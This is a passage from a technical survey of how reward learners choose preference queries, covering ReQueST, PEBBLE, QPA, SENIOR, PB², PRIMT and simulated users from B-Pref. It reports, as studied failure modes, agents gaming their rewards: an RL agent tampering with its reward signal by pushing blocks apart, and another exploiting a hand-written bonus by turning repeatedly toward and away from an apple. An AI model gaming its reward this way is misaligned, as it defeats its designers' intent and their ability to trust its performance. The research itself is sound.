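### From recordings to a question

The method has five steps:

1. Record trajectories in the training environment without involving the person. Reddy and colleagues mostly used random actions, but safe demonstrations would also do.
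2. Train a generative model on the recordings. One part gives the probability of each starting state, and the other, the dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. Search for the trajectory τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). Here J is an acquisition function, p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the generative model and λ sets how much realism counts.
4. Ask the person to label every step, retrain the reward model on all the labels so far and return to step 3.
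5. When the person is satisfied, let the agent act by model predictive control: it plans ahead with the dynamics and reward models, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again.

The probability of a trajectory multiplies the probabilities of its parts:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

In Sadigh's driving method, the search chose the controls and the simulator computed the cars' motion. ReQueST's search can also choose the states, including states that the actions would never produce, which the λ term penalises. Suppose one clip has J = 0.6 and log p = −2, while another has J = 0.9 but log p = −20 because the car jumps sideways. At λ = 0 the second clip scores higher, but at λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.4 and −1.1, so the first scores higher. Reddy and colleagues write λ = ∞ for the strictest setting, in which the dynamics model computes every state after the first.

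When states are images, the search works on versions compressed by a variational autoencoder like the one in *CRED*. In a car-racing game, the search still produced incomprehensible clips, even at high values of λ. Reddy and colleagues therefore started each clip from a recorded state and had the search reweight the dynamics model's predictions instead of choosing the next state freely.

### Four acquisition functions

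Ideally, the learner would use the query that most improves the agent's later performance. Computing that query is impractical, so ReQueST uses four substitute objectives and produces one trajectory for each in every round.

| What J favours | What the question should expose | Typical clip in the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among reward models | States where a label would change the predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
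| High predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the reward model rates as good | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Low predicted reward | Unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary driving | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Distance from labelled trajectories | Behaviour the person has not yet judged | The car stands still |

For the first, ReQueST trains four networks on the same labels from different random starting points. It scores each step by how much each network's label probabilities differ from the average, which is the information-gain formula with networks in place of sampled weights. (Reddy and colleagues list mutual information, another name for information gain, as an alternative they didn't test, but it is identical to their score.)

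ReQueST averages this score over the steps of a trajectory, so it ignores overlap between them. Fifty nearly identical steps at one doubtful spot score as well as fifty different doubtful steps. This may be why the car slowed down at the edge of the road.

The high-reward questions target reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high predicted reward for behaviour nobody wants. On a simple navigation map, the first demonstrations contained neutral states near the start and good states at the goal, further up and to the right. From these, the reward model predicted that states even further in that direction would also be good. The first high-reward questions were therefore in the far corner. After the simulated user labelled them neutral, later questions clustered inside the goal.

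The person can also use these questions to decide when to stop. They can finish when the high-reward clips look good, the low-reward clips look bad, and the uncertain clips are hard for a person to judge too.

### What labels leave out

The reward model turns its label probabilities into a reward with fixed constants:

R = p(good) · R_good + p(neutral) · R_neutral + p(unsafe) · R_unsafe.

Reddy and colleagues chose the constants themselves. Good, neutral and unsafe steps are worth 1, 0 and −10 on the navigation map, and 10, 0 and −1 in the racing game, where they wanted to avoid an overcautious driver. A step with a 20% chance of being good and an 80% chance of being unsafe is worth −7.8 with the navigation constants and +1.2 with the racing constants.

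The person's labels show where the unsafe states are, but the designer decides how much risk to accept for more progress. Asking the person to compare a fast drive that clips the grass with a slow one that stays on the road would let them judge that tradeoff.

### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks. In the navigation task, the agent has to reach a goal region in the lower left of a unit square and avoid a trap in the upper right. It starts in the lower-left corner during training and in the upper-right corner during the test, so it has to get around a trap that it had no reason to go near during training.

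Car Racing is a top-down video game. Driving onto a new patch of road is good, returning to a patch the car has already visited is neutral, and leaving the road is unsafe. The third task was to classify handwritten digits, with 5 to 9 in the training environment and 0 to 4 in the test environment.

The main baselines were limited to queries about behaviour they had carried out in the training environment. One followed the policy that looked best under the current reward model, and the other acted at random. All methods started from a few labelled, mediocre demonstrations where the task allowed it.

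On the navigation map, ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models correctly classified none of the unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75% and never completed the task. In Car Racing, ReQueST's agent earned more true reward than those of both baselines. A program answered every question in these experiments, and each result is an average over only three random seeds.

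### A map that favoured synthesis

The navigation result provides little evidence about learned models, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics for this task by hand. Each query was a single jump from the starting corner to any position on the map, with λ = 0. In effect, the learner requested a label of good, neutral or unsafe for a chosen position, which is close to one of Angluin's membership queries.

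The baselines had almost no chance of finding the trap. The agent moves at most 0.01 per step and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent that picks a new random direction at each step typically ends up within about 0.3 of where it started. The trap is near the opposite corner, 1.4 away.

A fairer baseline, which used queries about random positions across the whole map, also learned, but more slowly than ReQueST. Most of the advantage on this task therefore came simply from allowing queries about distant positions.

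The digit task had a similar bias because the generative model was trained on all ten digits, including five missing from the baselines' training data. When Reddy and colleagues tested the navigation and digit reward models under the training conditions, ReQueST's synthetic behaviour worked about as well as the baselines' real behaviour from the same environment, or worse.

Car Racing is better evidence because the training and test conditions were the same, the dynamics model was learned from recordings, and ReQueST still beat both baselines. ReQueST also clearly beat random trajectories from the same dynamics model, so the acquisition functions helped on this task.

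### Realism against informativeness

The best value of λ differed from task to task:

- For digits, an intermediate value worked best.
- On the navigation map, Reddy and colleagues tried only the two extremes, and λ = 0 was essential.
- In Car Racing, λ = ∞ worked best. Unrealistic clips are little use when the agent will face the same conditions in the test.

In the navigation task, one-step queries with λ = ∞ could cover only points within 0.01 of the start. A realistic 142-step trajectory could have crossed the whole map, so the result doesn't prove that queries have to show physically impossible motion.

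The digit experiment also raises the problem Baum and Lang ran into. Reddy and colleagues describe the most uncertain images as ambiguous but coherent, but a program labelled them, so the experiment didn't test whether people could read them. With human labellers, the best λ would probably be higher.

Removing one acquisition function at a time showed that their value also depends on the task. Dropping uncertainty hurt performance on the digits and the navigation map, where dropping any of the others made no difference. Novelty helped with the digits early on but hurt later, because it kept producing grainy versions of the same few digits. In Car Racing, the most realistic task, the biggest loss came from dropping the low-reward questions, the simplest of the four scores, because the learner then saw too few examples of leaving the road.

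### Human labellers in a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with human contractors. The agent sees a 3D arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples, one of which is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, the distance between two red blocks sets the reward that a conventional agent receives, so touching a block amounts to tampering with the reward.

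The dynamics model needed far more human effort than the reward model. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to stay safe and to try everything. Feedback on the synthetic clips took ten hours. The contractors drew reward sketches instead of using the three labels. A reward sketch is a curve that rises as the agent gets closer to an apple and drops to its minimum near danger.

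In the cliff version, training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than conventional reinforcement learning, and all of the falls with ReQueST were contractors' mistakes during exploration. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. The conventional agent ate all three but fell more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. In the other version, the conventional agent pushed the blocks apart to hold its reward at a high value and barely did the task. Only ReQueST produced a competent agent in that version.

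Richer feedback helped a great deal. With the original three labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about ten of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had few examples of success. A sketch also gives credit for getting closer to an apple, which happens in many more clips.

This is good evidence that the whole process can work with people, but weaker evidence for query synthesis. Of the 700 clips, 500 came from random actions. Rahtz and colleagues optimised the other 200 for high or low predicted reward, but not for uncertainty or novelty. They didn't test a reward model trained on random clips alone, and performance levelled off after about 250 sketches, so the optimised clips may have added little.

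Poor picture quality limited both the contractors and the agent. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to sketch zero if they couldn't tell what was happening, so an unreadable clip was recorded as if they had judged it neutral.

The agent also exploited a rule that Rahtz and colleagues had written by hand. Since the sketches rewarded being near an apple, the best policy would have been to stand next to one forever. To prevent this, they added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and soon fell below 0.1, as it would when the agent ate an apple. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, turning back and repeating. High-reward questions are meant to reveal this sort of behaviour, but the answers can only correct the learned part of a reward.

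Two practical problems would be worse on a physical robot. Planning an episode of about 15 seconds took 15 minutes on 50 machines. The researchers also had no reliable way to judge a reward model in advance, so they chose its settings by running agents in the actual arena, and the count of falls doesn't include those runs.

### Comparisons inside a learned model

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) replaces the step-by-step labels with comparisons between clips. Its method, MoP-RL, takes these clips from the agent's own planning. The planner samples many action sequences, predicts where each one leads, keeps those with the highest predicted reward and samples new sequences near them. After several rounds, the sequences converge on the plan the agent currently predicts is best.

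MoP-RL saves sequences from every round, so its pool contains early failures as well as later, refined plans. It then selects the pairs with the highest information gain as queries. Pairs from the last round alone would look too similar to judge, much like those from the mean-belief baseline in *CRED*. Generating the sequences requires no extra computation, because the agent had to plan anyway.

With 60 comparisons on a simple maze, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 training runs. PEBBLE, which learns without a dynamics model, needed 200. But MoP-RL had already used 1,000 runs to learn the dynamics, while PEBBLE's preliminary exploration took 150. Liu and colleagues point out that one dynamics model can serve many people. If PEBBLE's exploration could also be shared, and all runs count equally, both methods would need 1,150 runs in total for five people. The simulated user made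 no mistakes and skipped nearly tied pairs.

A question can also mislead if the dynamics model is wrong. ReQueST's log p(τ) gives limited protection because it comes from a single model, which may assign a high probability to a step unlike anything in its data. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) instead considers all the dynamics models that fit the recordings reasonably well and penalises steps where their predictions differ.

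Their method, Sim-OPRL, is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about dynamics. In choosing questions, it favours behaviour that might be excellent but avoids regions that the recordings barely cover. Like the regret method of Wilde and colleagues, it tries to narrow down which policy is best and ignores other uncertainty about the reward.

Pace and colleagues also show why more answers can't make up for poor recordings. For the simpler case in which the questions use recorded trajectories, they prove that the policy falls short of the best one by at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded steps, and the second with the square root of the number of answers. Collecting four times as many answers therefore halves the second term but doesn't change the first.

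### Letting the person drive

Rahtz and colleagues checked their dynamics model by using a keyboard to move around inside it. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) also have a person act inside a learned model, but they do so to produce the questions. The person drives in a learned version of Car Racing for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The program then cuts these drives into short clips and picks pairs at random.

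They compared this with their own run of ReQueST on the same game. The table gives the human time for the best model each method produced.

| Source of the clips | Feedback | Answering time | Other time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST's optimisation | 3,675 labels | 102 min | 242 min waiting |
| The person's driving | 2,205 labels | 61 min | 5 min driving |
| The person's driving | 500 comparisons | 59 min | 5 min driving |

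ReQueST took over three minutes to compute each 50-step clip. The person's clips were also more varied, and labels on them led to better driving. However, this advantage was only weakly significant (p = 0.06), and the cars spent about as much time on the grass either way.

Comparisons did considerably better than labels for the same amount of the person's time. Their advantage per question was even larger, because a comparison took about seven seconds and a label under two. This supports replacing ReQueST's labels with comparisons, though the main results come from one person's answers and ten test drives per model.

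Kazantzidis and colleagues also asked whether each clip was safe. If only one was, the learner treated it as preferred and trained the reward model to predict that choice with probability 1. For preferences between two safe clips, the target was 0.75. Under the softmax model, a reward gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.1 is enough to reach 0.75, but no finite gap reaches 1, so training keeps widening it. The car trained this way spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain comparisons, but it covered less road than the version with an "about equal" option. The method failed when more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

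Driving inside the model works only if the person can control the agent. For someone who can't steer a robot arm, a computed question is better. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest combining the two by adding a few optimised clips at the end to cover whatever the person missed.

### Queries from language and video models

Large pretrained models are another source of clips. In *PRIMT* (2025), a language model writes code to generate trajectories, which makes them more physically plausible than when it outputs raw numbers. The language model also changes a few steps of a preferred trajectory to make it worse. Since the two versions differ only in those steps, the reward model can learn which part of the behaviour mattered. A language model checks that the edited version is worse, so these comparisons reflect its judgement and may not match a particular person's taste.

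Video models could remove much of the blur that Rahtz and colleagues encountered. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), Nvidia trained its Cosmos models on 20 million hours of real-world video. The contractors recorded about 46 hours. The survey also describes GAIA-1, which generates driving scenes from video, text and actions, and so could in principle show a person two ways to pass the same car.

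Much of the recent work that combines video models with human comparisons instead aims to improve the models. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) covers methods that use comparisons between generated clips to improve the generator. *RENEW* (2026) uses people's preferences to make a dynamics model's predictions more faithful. In both cases, people choose the better video. A learner that treated this choice as a preference about driving could infer that someone likes tight passes when they only disliked the flickering road in the other clip.

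Better pictures also don't guarantee correct predictions. *Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (2026) trains a robot's world model by comparing several predicted futures. Feedback on visual detail alone gave the best picture quality, but adding feedback on whether the outcome made sense for the robot's actions gave a higher average in an external evaluation. For a preference query, the outcome matters more than picture quality. If a clip wrongly shows a dropped cup landing unharmed, the person may reasonably choose it, and the learner will underestimate how much they mind the robot dropping things.

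## Choosing questions while a neural reward and a policy are training

Most research on simulated walking robots and robot arms uses clips from the agent's own practice. A policy acts in the simulator, a person compares short segments of its behaviour, a neural reward model learns from the answers, and the policy trains on the predicted reward. The learner picks its questions from recorded segments instead of computing new trajectories. These segments take no extra computation to produce because the agent has to practise anyway, which makes this approach the main alternative to query synthesis.

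### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the approach to deep neural networks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They estimated that 5,000 answers would take about five hours of human labour, or 3.6 seconds per answer, and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Their agent learned only from its most recent experience, because the reward model keeps changing and the rewards for older experience become outdated.

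Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found a simple way to reuse the older experience. Their loop has five steps:

1. Before any questions, the agent explores. It earns a reward of log(distance) for each state, measured to the k-th nearest state it has already recorded, so it seeks out unfamiliar states.
2. At regular intervals, the program picks pairs of recorded segments and the person compares them.
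3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.
4. The program recalculates the reward of every recorded step with the new model.
5. The policy trains on the updated recording and continues to act until the next round of questions.

Step 1 helps because an untrained policy moves at random, and two clips of random twitching are hard to compare. Step 4 keeps the recording usable when the reward model changes. If the old model gave a stumble a reward of 0.6 and the new one gives it 0.1, then without step 4 the policy would go on training with the old reward of 0.6.

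The choice model is the usual softmax, where a segment's reward is the sum of the network's predictions for each step. Training minimizes the average of −log P(chosen segment) over the answers.

### Measuring uncertainty with several networks

Like ReQueST, PEBBLE can't compute which question would most improve the agent. Lee and colleagues used three simpler rules: picking pairs at random, pairs on which several reward models disagree, and pairs with high entropy.

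For the second rule, the program trains K networks on the same answers, again as in ReQueST. Let P_k be the probability of choosing segment A according to network k, and P̄ the average of these probabilities. Then

disagreement = (1/K) Σ_k (P_k − P̄)²

entropy = −P̄ log₂ P̄ − (1 − P̄) log₂(1 − P̄).

Here are the scores for three possible questions and three networks, with information gain for comparison.

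| Question | Chance of "A" in each network | Entropy | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 1.00 bits | 0.042 | 0.13 bits |
| 3 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | 0.58 bits | 0.034 | 0.21 bits |

Entropy, like volume removal, ranks questions by how close the average prediction is to 50:50, so it has the same weakness. It scores the first two questions equally, although question 1 may show two clips of a robot standing still. Disagreement is highest for question 2. Information gain is highest for question 3, because two of the networks make almost certain predictions and an unexpected answer would be strong evidence against them.

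All three scores depend on the networks differing where they lack information. If the networks all make the same mistake on a question, all three scores will indicate that the question is already settled.

### Questions about behaviour the policy has left behind

An agent that has learned to walk may still have thousands of recorded steps from when it kept falling over. The reward models may disagree most about those falls, but knowing which fall is better does little to improve a policy that no longer falls. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* and argued that it explains why carefully selected questions had often done only marginally better than random ones.

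In one demonstration, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 square to reach a goal, moving at most one unit along each axis per step. Most of PEBBLE's queries were about places that the current policy no longer visited, whether they were selected at random or by disagreement. Limiting queries to recent segments led to much better performance. The learned reward differed from the true one, but it penalised detours more strictly and so gave the policy clearer guidance.

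QPA (query-policy alignment) takes its questions from the most recent trajectories and trains the policy more often on recent experience. Restricting questions to recent trajectories matters more as the recording grows. If an agent has recorded 250 episodes and only the last 30 resemble its current behaviour, random selection draws both clips for a question from those 30 only 1.4% of the time. In tests on walking robots, QPA performed worse when 20% or 50% of the questions came from the whole recording.

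Like the regret method of Wilde and colleagues, QPA ignores errors in the reward that don't affect behaviour. But the regret method compares two behaviours that could each be the best, while QPA compares variations on the policy's current behaviour. If the policy is heading for the wrong part of a maze, QPA's questions are mostly about how to reach that part.

### Picking clips with clear, different movements

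Uncertainty scores can also select segments in which the robot hardly moves. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead draws random pairs of segments, keeps the 30% with the most movement, and from these selects the pairs whose main directions of movement have the lowest cosine similarity. It measures movement by how thinly the positions of the robot's hand are spread.

The program finds each main direction with principal component analysis, which returns the line along which the positions vary most, but not the direction of travel along it. A hand moving towards a door handle and a hand retracing the same path away from it therefore get the same line and count as similar, although a person could easily tell them apart. Comparing the displacement from the first position to the last would fix this.

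SENIOR also influences what the agent records by giving it a bonus for positions that are common in the preference data but rare in its own recent experience. This bonus shrinks as training continues.

Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a widely used benchmark for simulated manipulation, with 250 to 1,000 answers per task. They added it to both PEBBLE and MRN, which also adjusts the reward model according to how well the policy's value estimates fit the answers. The table gives the average success rate over the six tasks.

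| Method | After 500,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| QPA | 45% | 53% |
| PEBBLE with SENIOR | 76% | 86% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| MRN with SENIOR | 88% | 97% |

QPA's performance relative to PEBBLE varied widely between tasks, which its average does not show. QPA did much better at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) and much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). Querying recent segments therefore does not reliably improve performance on its own.

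SENIOR's large gain must have come from clips that taught the reward model more or from a bonus that led the agent to better experience. Easier comparisons were the main argument for the selection rule, but they can't explain the gain, because a program answered the questions by comparing true rewards and could do so equally well for any pair. Both the clips and the bonus seem to have helped, since each part alone improved on MRN, with selection mattering more for locking a door and the bonus more for pressing a handle. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, success fell sharply, so clips that are easy to compare could help further with real people.

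### Several policies instead of one

A single policy that keeps improving on the current reward produces ever more similar clips. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, train three policies at once and compare segments across them. One policy, the anchor, simply maximises the current reward model. The other two get an extra reward for visiting states that the rest of the group doesn't:

r(s, a) + λ log q(i | s).

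Here q(i | s) is the probability that state s came from policy i, according to a network trained to tell the policies apart. Log q is log(1/3) = −1.10 in a state that all three policies visit equally often, and −0.05 in a state that is 95% likely to come from policy i. With λ = 0.5, the second state gives policy i 0.52 more per step than the first, before the program normalises the bonus.

A policy gets this bonus only while its return is at least 90% of the anchor's, so that it isn't rewarded for behavior that is different but useless. The rule works as intended only for positive returns. If the anchor's return is −100, the threshold is −90, and the other policies have to do better than the anchor to get the bonus. After each round of questions, the other two policies restart as copies of the anchor, and the bonus pauses, typically for 5,000 steps, while they adjust to the new reward.

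In a maze test, QPA and PB² began with the same four answers, and both learned to favour a dead-end region in the upper left. QPA was still there after 20 answers. One of PB²'s three policies found a better route after 12 answers. Comparing this route with the other policies' paths corrected the reward model, and by 16 answers all three policies were following the better route.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the true return over five runs on the two navigation tasks, where higher is better. The last column shows results for a simple version of the posterior sampling method of Novoseller and colleagues. This version also uses several policies, but each has its own reward network instead of the bonus.

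| Task | Answers | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open square | 4 | −211 ± 59 | −406 ± 165 | −324 ± 66 | −321 ± 95 |
| | 6 | −141 ± 49 | −285 ± 160 | −156 ± 41 | −168 ± 46 |
| | 8 | −179 ± 71 | −235 ± 155 | −196 ± 96 | −214 ± 79 |
| | 10 | −127 ± 19 | −112 ± 24 | −165 ± 71 | −116 ± 14 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 ± 4 | 31 ± 37 | 33 ± 31 | 30 ± 57 |
| | 12 | 85 ± 45 | 64 ± 55 | 81 ± 63 | 73 ± 26 |
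| | 16 | 132 ± 29 | 116 ± 19 | 91 ± 60 | 118 ± 71 |
| | 20 | 146 ± 29 | 111 ± 14 | 98 ± 53 | 107 ± 75 |

PB² had a fairly clear lead with four answers on the open square and with 20 in the maze. Most of the other gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. PB² came last in the maze with eight answers, and its average on the open square got worse between six and eight answers, which is probably chance.

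The stronger evidence comes from tests on walking robots with imperfect answers. Driss and colleagues used a simulated user from *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, that answers at random when two segments have similar returns. With perfect answers, PB² and QPA performed about equally well. When the user guessed on pairs whose returns differed by less than 10%, PB² reached a return of about 750 on a walking task, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. A varied group of policies produces fewer near-ties, so the user guesses less often.

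Posterior sampling uses several policies but did only about as well as QPA on these tasks. Driss and colleagues found that its reward networks learned very similar rewards, so its policies behaved alike. Disagreement-based selection could have the same problem, because it also relies on differences between reward networks.

### Trajectories written by a language model

Early in training, even a varied group of policies may produce no good trajectories. *PRIMT* therefore uses query synthesis before training starts, running the code written by its language model from different starting positions and with different settings, such as the height at which the arm approaches an object. It adds the resulting trajectories to the agent's recording. *PRIMT* doesn't assume that these trajectories are good, but uses them as reference points, because it is easier to compare a clumsy grasp with aimless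 waving than to compare two clips of aimless waving.

Later in training, *PRIMT* adds the copies of preferred trajectories that the language model has made worse. An extra term in the reward model's training tells it which steps differ. With r for the reward of a step in the original trajectory and r′ for the same step in the edited copy, the term is

Σ log(1 + exp(r′ − r)) over the edited steps + Σ (r − r′)² over all other steps.

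The first sum pushes the reward of the edited steps below that of the originals, and the second keeps the remaining rewards equal.

The edits in *PRIMT* may not be physically possible. The language model changes one key step, smooths two or three steps on either side and leaves the rest unchanged. If the edit makes the gripper close too late, the object should stay on the table, but the edited copy still shows the arm lifting it. The reward model may then learn to penalise impossible motion instead of the mistake that the edit was meant to show. To avoid impossible motion, the APReL library does not allow edits of this kind.

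The experiments covered two locomotion and six manipulation tasks, with policies trained using PEBBLE. All the answers came from language and vision models, except in one baseline that used the true reward and had no written or edited trajectories. *PRIMT* still beat that baseline on two of the eight tasks and generally learned faster at the start, probably because of its extra trajectories. In tests on two of the tasks, removing the written trajectories slowed early learning, but performance ended at a similar level. Removing either the edited trajectories or the extra training term clearly lowered the final success rate.

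### How much selection helps

Two studies from 2026 compared selected questions with random ones. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for several people with conflicting priorities and learns a separate reward model for each person. One test, with two simulated users and a running robot, compared random selection with an entropy rule that chose the most uncertain pairs from a candidate set ten times as large as needed. The entropy rule did consistently better over five runs, but only by a small margin.

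Segment length made more difference. With 300 questions per user, learning was faster at first with segments of 1 or 35 steps, but performance levelled off after about 200,000 training steps. Performance with 50-step segments then overtook it and kept improving. Adikari and colleagues conclude that how much behaviour a question covers matters more than which segments it shows. However, longer segments take longer to watch, so the same number of questions requires more effort from the user.

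Question selection could not help much in this test because all the questions came from 100,000 steps of exploration that the agent had recorded before the first answer. Three hundred pairs of 50-step segments contain 30,000 steps, so even random selection showed the user a large part of the recording. The entropy rule also couldn't select questions about anything the policy learned later, the situation Hu and colleagues warn about.

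Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, gave their learner a much wider choice of questions. After eight initial answers, it could ask just 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs of segments. The segments came from 12 datasets in D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behaviour that includes mazes, running robots and a robot hand twirling a pen. They compared five ways of representing a reward network's uncertainty and ran each 12 times per task, with questions chosen by information gain and at random. A simulated user gave the less likely answer to about 5% to 15% of questions.

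The table shows how much selection improved the log-likelihood of the correct predictions on 3,000 test questions, averaged over the course of learning.

| Uncertainty from | Gain over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| An ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| A Gaussian fitted around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampled weights in the last layer only | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
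| PreferenceEKF, their own method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Randomly switching off parts of one network | −0.02 | 0.825 |

PreferenceEKF keeps a belief over the weights of a single network. The network Zhou and Biyik used has about 5,000 weights when a state consists of 11 numbers, so a Gaussian belief over all of them would need a covariance matrix with about 25 million entries. They instead train the network briefly on the first eight answers, record how its weights change and extract 200 main directions of change. The belief covers only these directions, so the matrix has only 40,000 entries.

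An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity from noisy measurements, then updates the mean μ of the belief after each answer:

μ ← μ + K(y − p).

y is 1 if the person picked A and 0 if they picked B, p is the predicted chance of A, and K is larger when the belief is uncertain and the answer depends strongly on the weights. In a one-dimensional example, the variance is 1 and moving one unit changes the reward gap by 2. With p at 0.5 and the paper's noise setting of 0.07, the answer "A" moves the mean by 0.78 and reduces the variance to 0.22. If p were 0.95, the same answer would move the mean by only 0.06.

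With this noise setting, the filter gives too much weight to answers when the two options are nearly tied. An answer with even odds has a variance of 0.25, and using that value would have moved the mean by 0.50. Zhou and Biyik report that the method is sensitive to its noise settings, so they may need some tuning for a new task.

With selected questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Selecting questions added only 0.01 to its score, so with random questions it must still have scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with selected ones. In this test, a better way of learning from each answer therefore raised the score more than selecting the questions did. PreferenceEKF was also about five times faster to train than the ensemble.

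The scoring rule helps explain why the two studies differ. Information gain was the only rule under which all five methods did about as well or better with selected questions than with random ones. Disagreement came second, and entropy, the rule used in *LEMUR*, came last. With either disagreement or entropy, the two most accurate methods gained nothing from selection.

Adikari and colleagues measured how well the agent performed, while Zhou and Biyik's main results are about predicting answers. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards learned from selected questions, the policies performed similarly across all five methods, and as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. As in the tests by Wilde and colleagues, a more accurate reward didn't necessarily lead to better behaviour.

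Zhou and Biyik also repeated the test with answers that an earlier project had crowdsourced from real people. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with selected questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a single reward model can't represent. If so, the result is weak evidence about learning from one consistent person, but it shows that gains measured with simulated users can disappear when the answers come from a crowd.

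## Testing the learner with simulated users and with people

Most of the results so far come from simulated users, and they apply to people only as far as those users resemble people.

### Choosing a simulated user's weights

*Asking Easy Questions* drew its users' weights uniformly from the unit sphere, which a program can do by drawing each weight from a normal distribution and dividing the vector by its length. *CRED* used cluster centres for its ten users, which ensures that they differ, whereas ten users drawn directly could include several that are nearly identical.

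Both methods produce many users with implausible tastes. In Driver, most people presumably put a positive weight on lane keeping and heading, and a negative weight on speed error and closeness. A random direction has all four signs right one time in 16, and half of all random users like being close to the other car. The real drivers in Bıyık and Sadigh's study mostly had similar weights, so a learner has to detect small differences to tell them apart, and its average performance over all directions is weak evidence of how well it does that.

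A simulated softmax user with β = 1 and a weight vector of length 1 picks the worse of two random trajectories about 27% of the time, if the features are independent and normally distributed with unit variance. Doubling the weights lowers this to about 17%. Readers therefore can't tell how noisy a test was if the paper reports only that it used "softmax answers".

### Simulated users that make mistakes

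*B-Pref* starts with an error-free simulated user, which it calls a teacher, and adds one human weakness at a time.

| Teacher | Setting | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞ | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Follows the softmax model |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | δ_skip > 0 | Gives no answer if both clips score below a threshold |
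| Equal | δ_equal > 0 | Calls the clips equally good if their totals are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The myopic teacher multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 once for every step that follows it. Suppose clip A earns 1 per step for the first 30 of its 50 steps, and clip B earns 1 per step for only the last ten. A has three times the total reward, but its discounted reward is 1.2 and B's is 6.5, so the myopic teacher picks B.

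Changing one setting at a time shows which weakness causes a problem, but a real person may be forgetful, careless and undecided at once. This function follows *B-Pref*'s algorithm and can combine them:

```python
def answer(a, b, beta=np.inf, gamma=1, eps=0, skip=-np.inf, equal=0):
    # a, b: true reward of each step in clips A and B
    if max(a.sum(), b.sum()) < skip:
        return None                      # no answer
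    if abs(a.sum() - b.sum()) < equal:
        return 0.5                       # equally good
    gap = (a - b) @ gamma ** np.arange(len(a))[::-1]
    p = gap > 0 if np.isinf(beta) else 1 / (1 + np.exp(-beta * gap))
    picks_a = np.random.rand() < p
    if np.random.rand() < eps:
        picks_a = not picks_a
    return float(picks_a)                # 1 = A, 0 = B
```

*B-Pref* tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. The softmax loss helps explain why a few wrong answers impair learning so much. If the reward model predicts a reward gap of 5, a correct answer adds 0.007 to the loss and a wrong one adds 5.0, as much as about 750 correct answers.

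In tests with a four-legged walking robot, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the error-free Oracle. The Oracle always prefers one clip, even when the two barely differ, and the reward model then learns to exaggerate that difference. This supports giving people an "about equal" button too.

A rule for selecting questions can produce more ties and still be the better rule. With the same robot and 2,000 questions, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement or entropy led to more "equally good" answers than choosing at random, but the trained policies earned higher returns.

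### Mistakes that depend on the clips

The Mistake teacher is as likely to confuse a fall with a perfect walk as it is to confuse two nearly identical walks. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead made the chance of a wrong answer depend on the clips. Their main types of mistake are:

- Similar clips: the chance of a wrong answer rises as the distance between the clips falls. One version is min(1, 1/distance²), which gives 6% at a distance of 4 and 25% at a distance of 2. Another version measures the distance after a neural network has compressed the clips.
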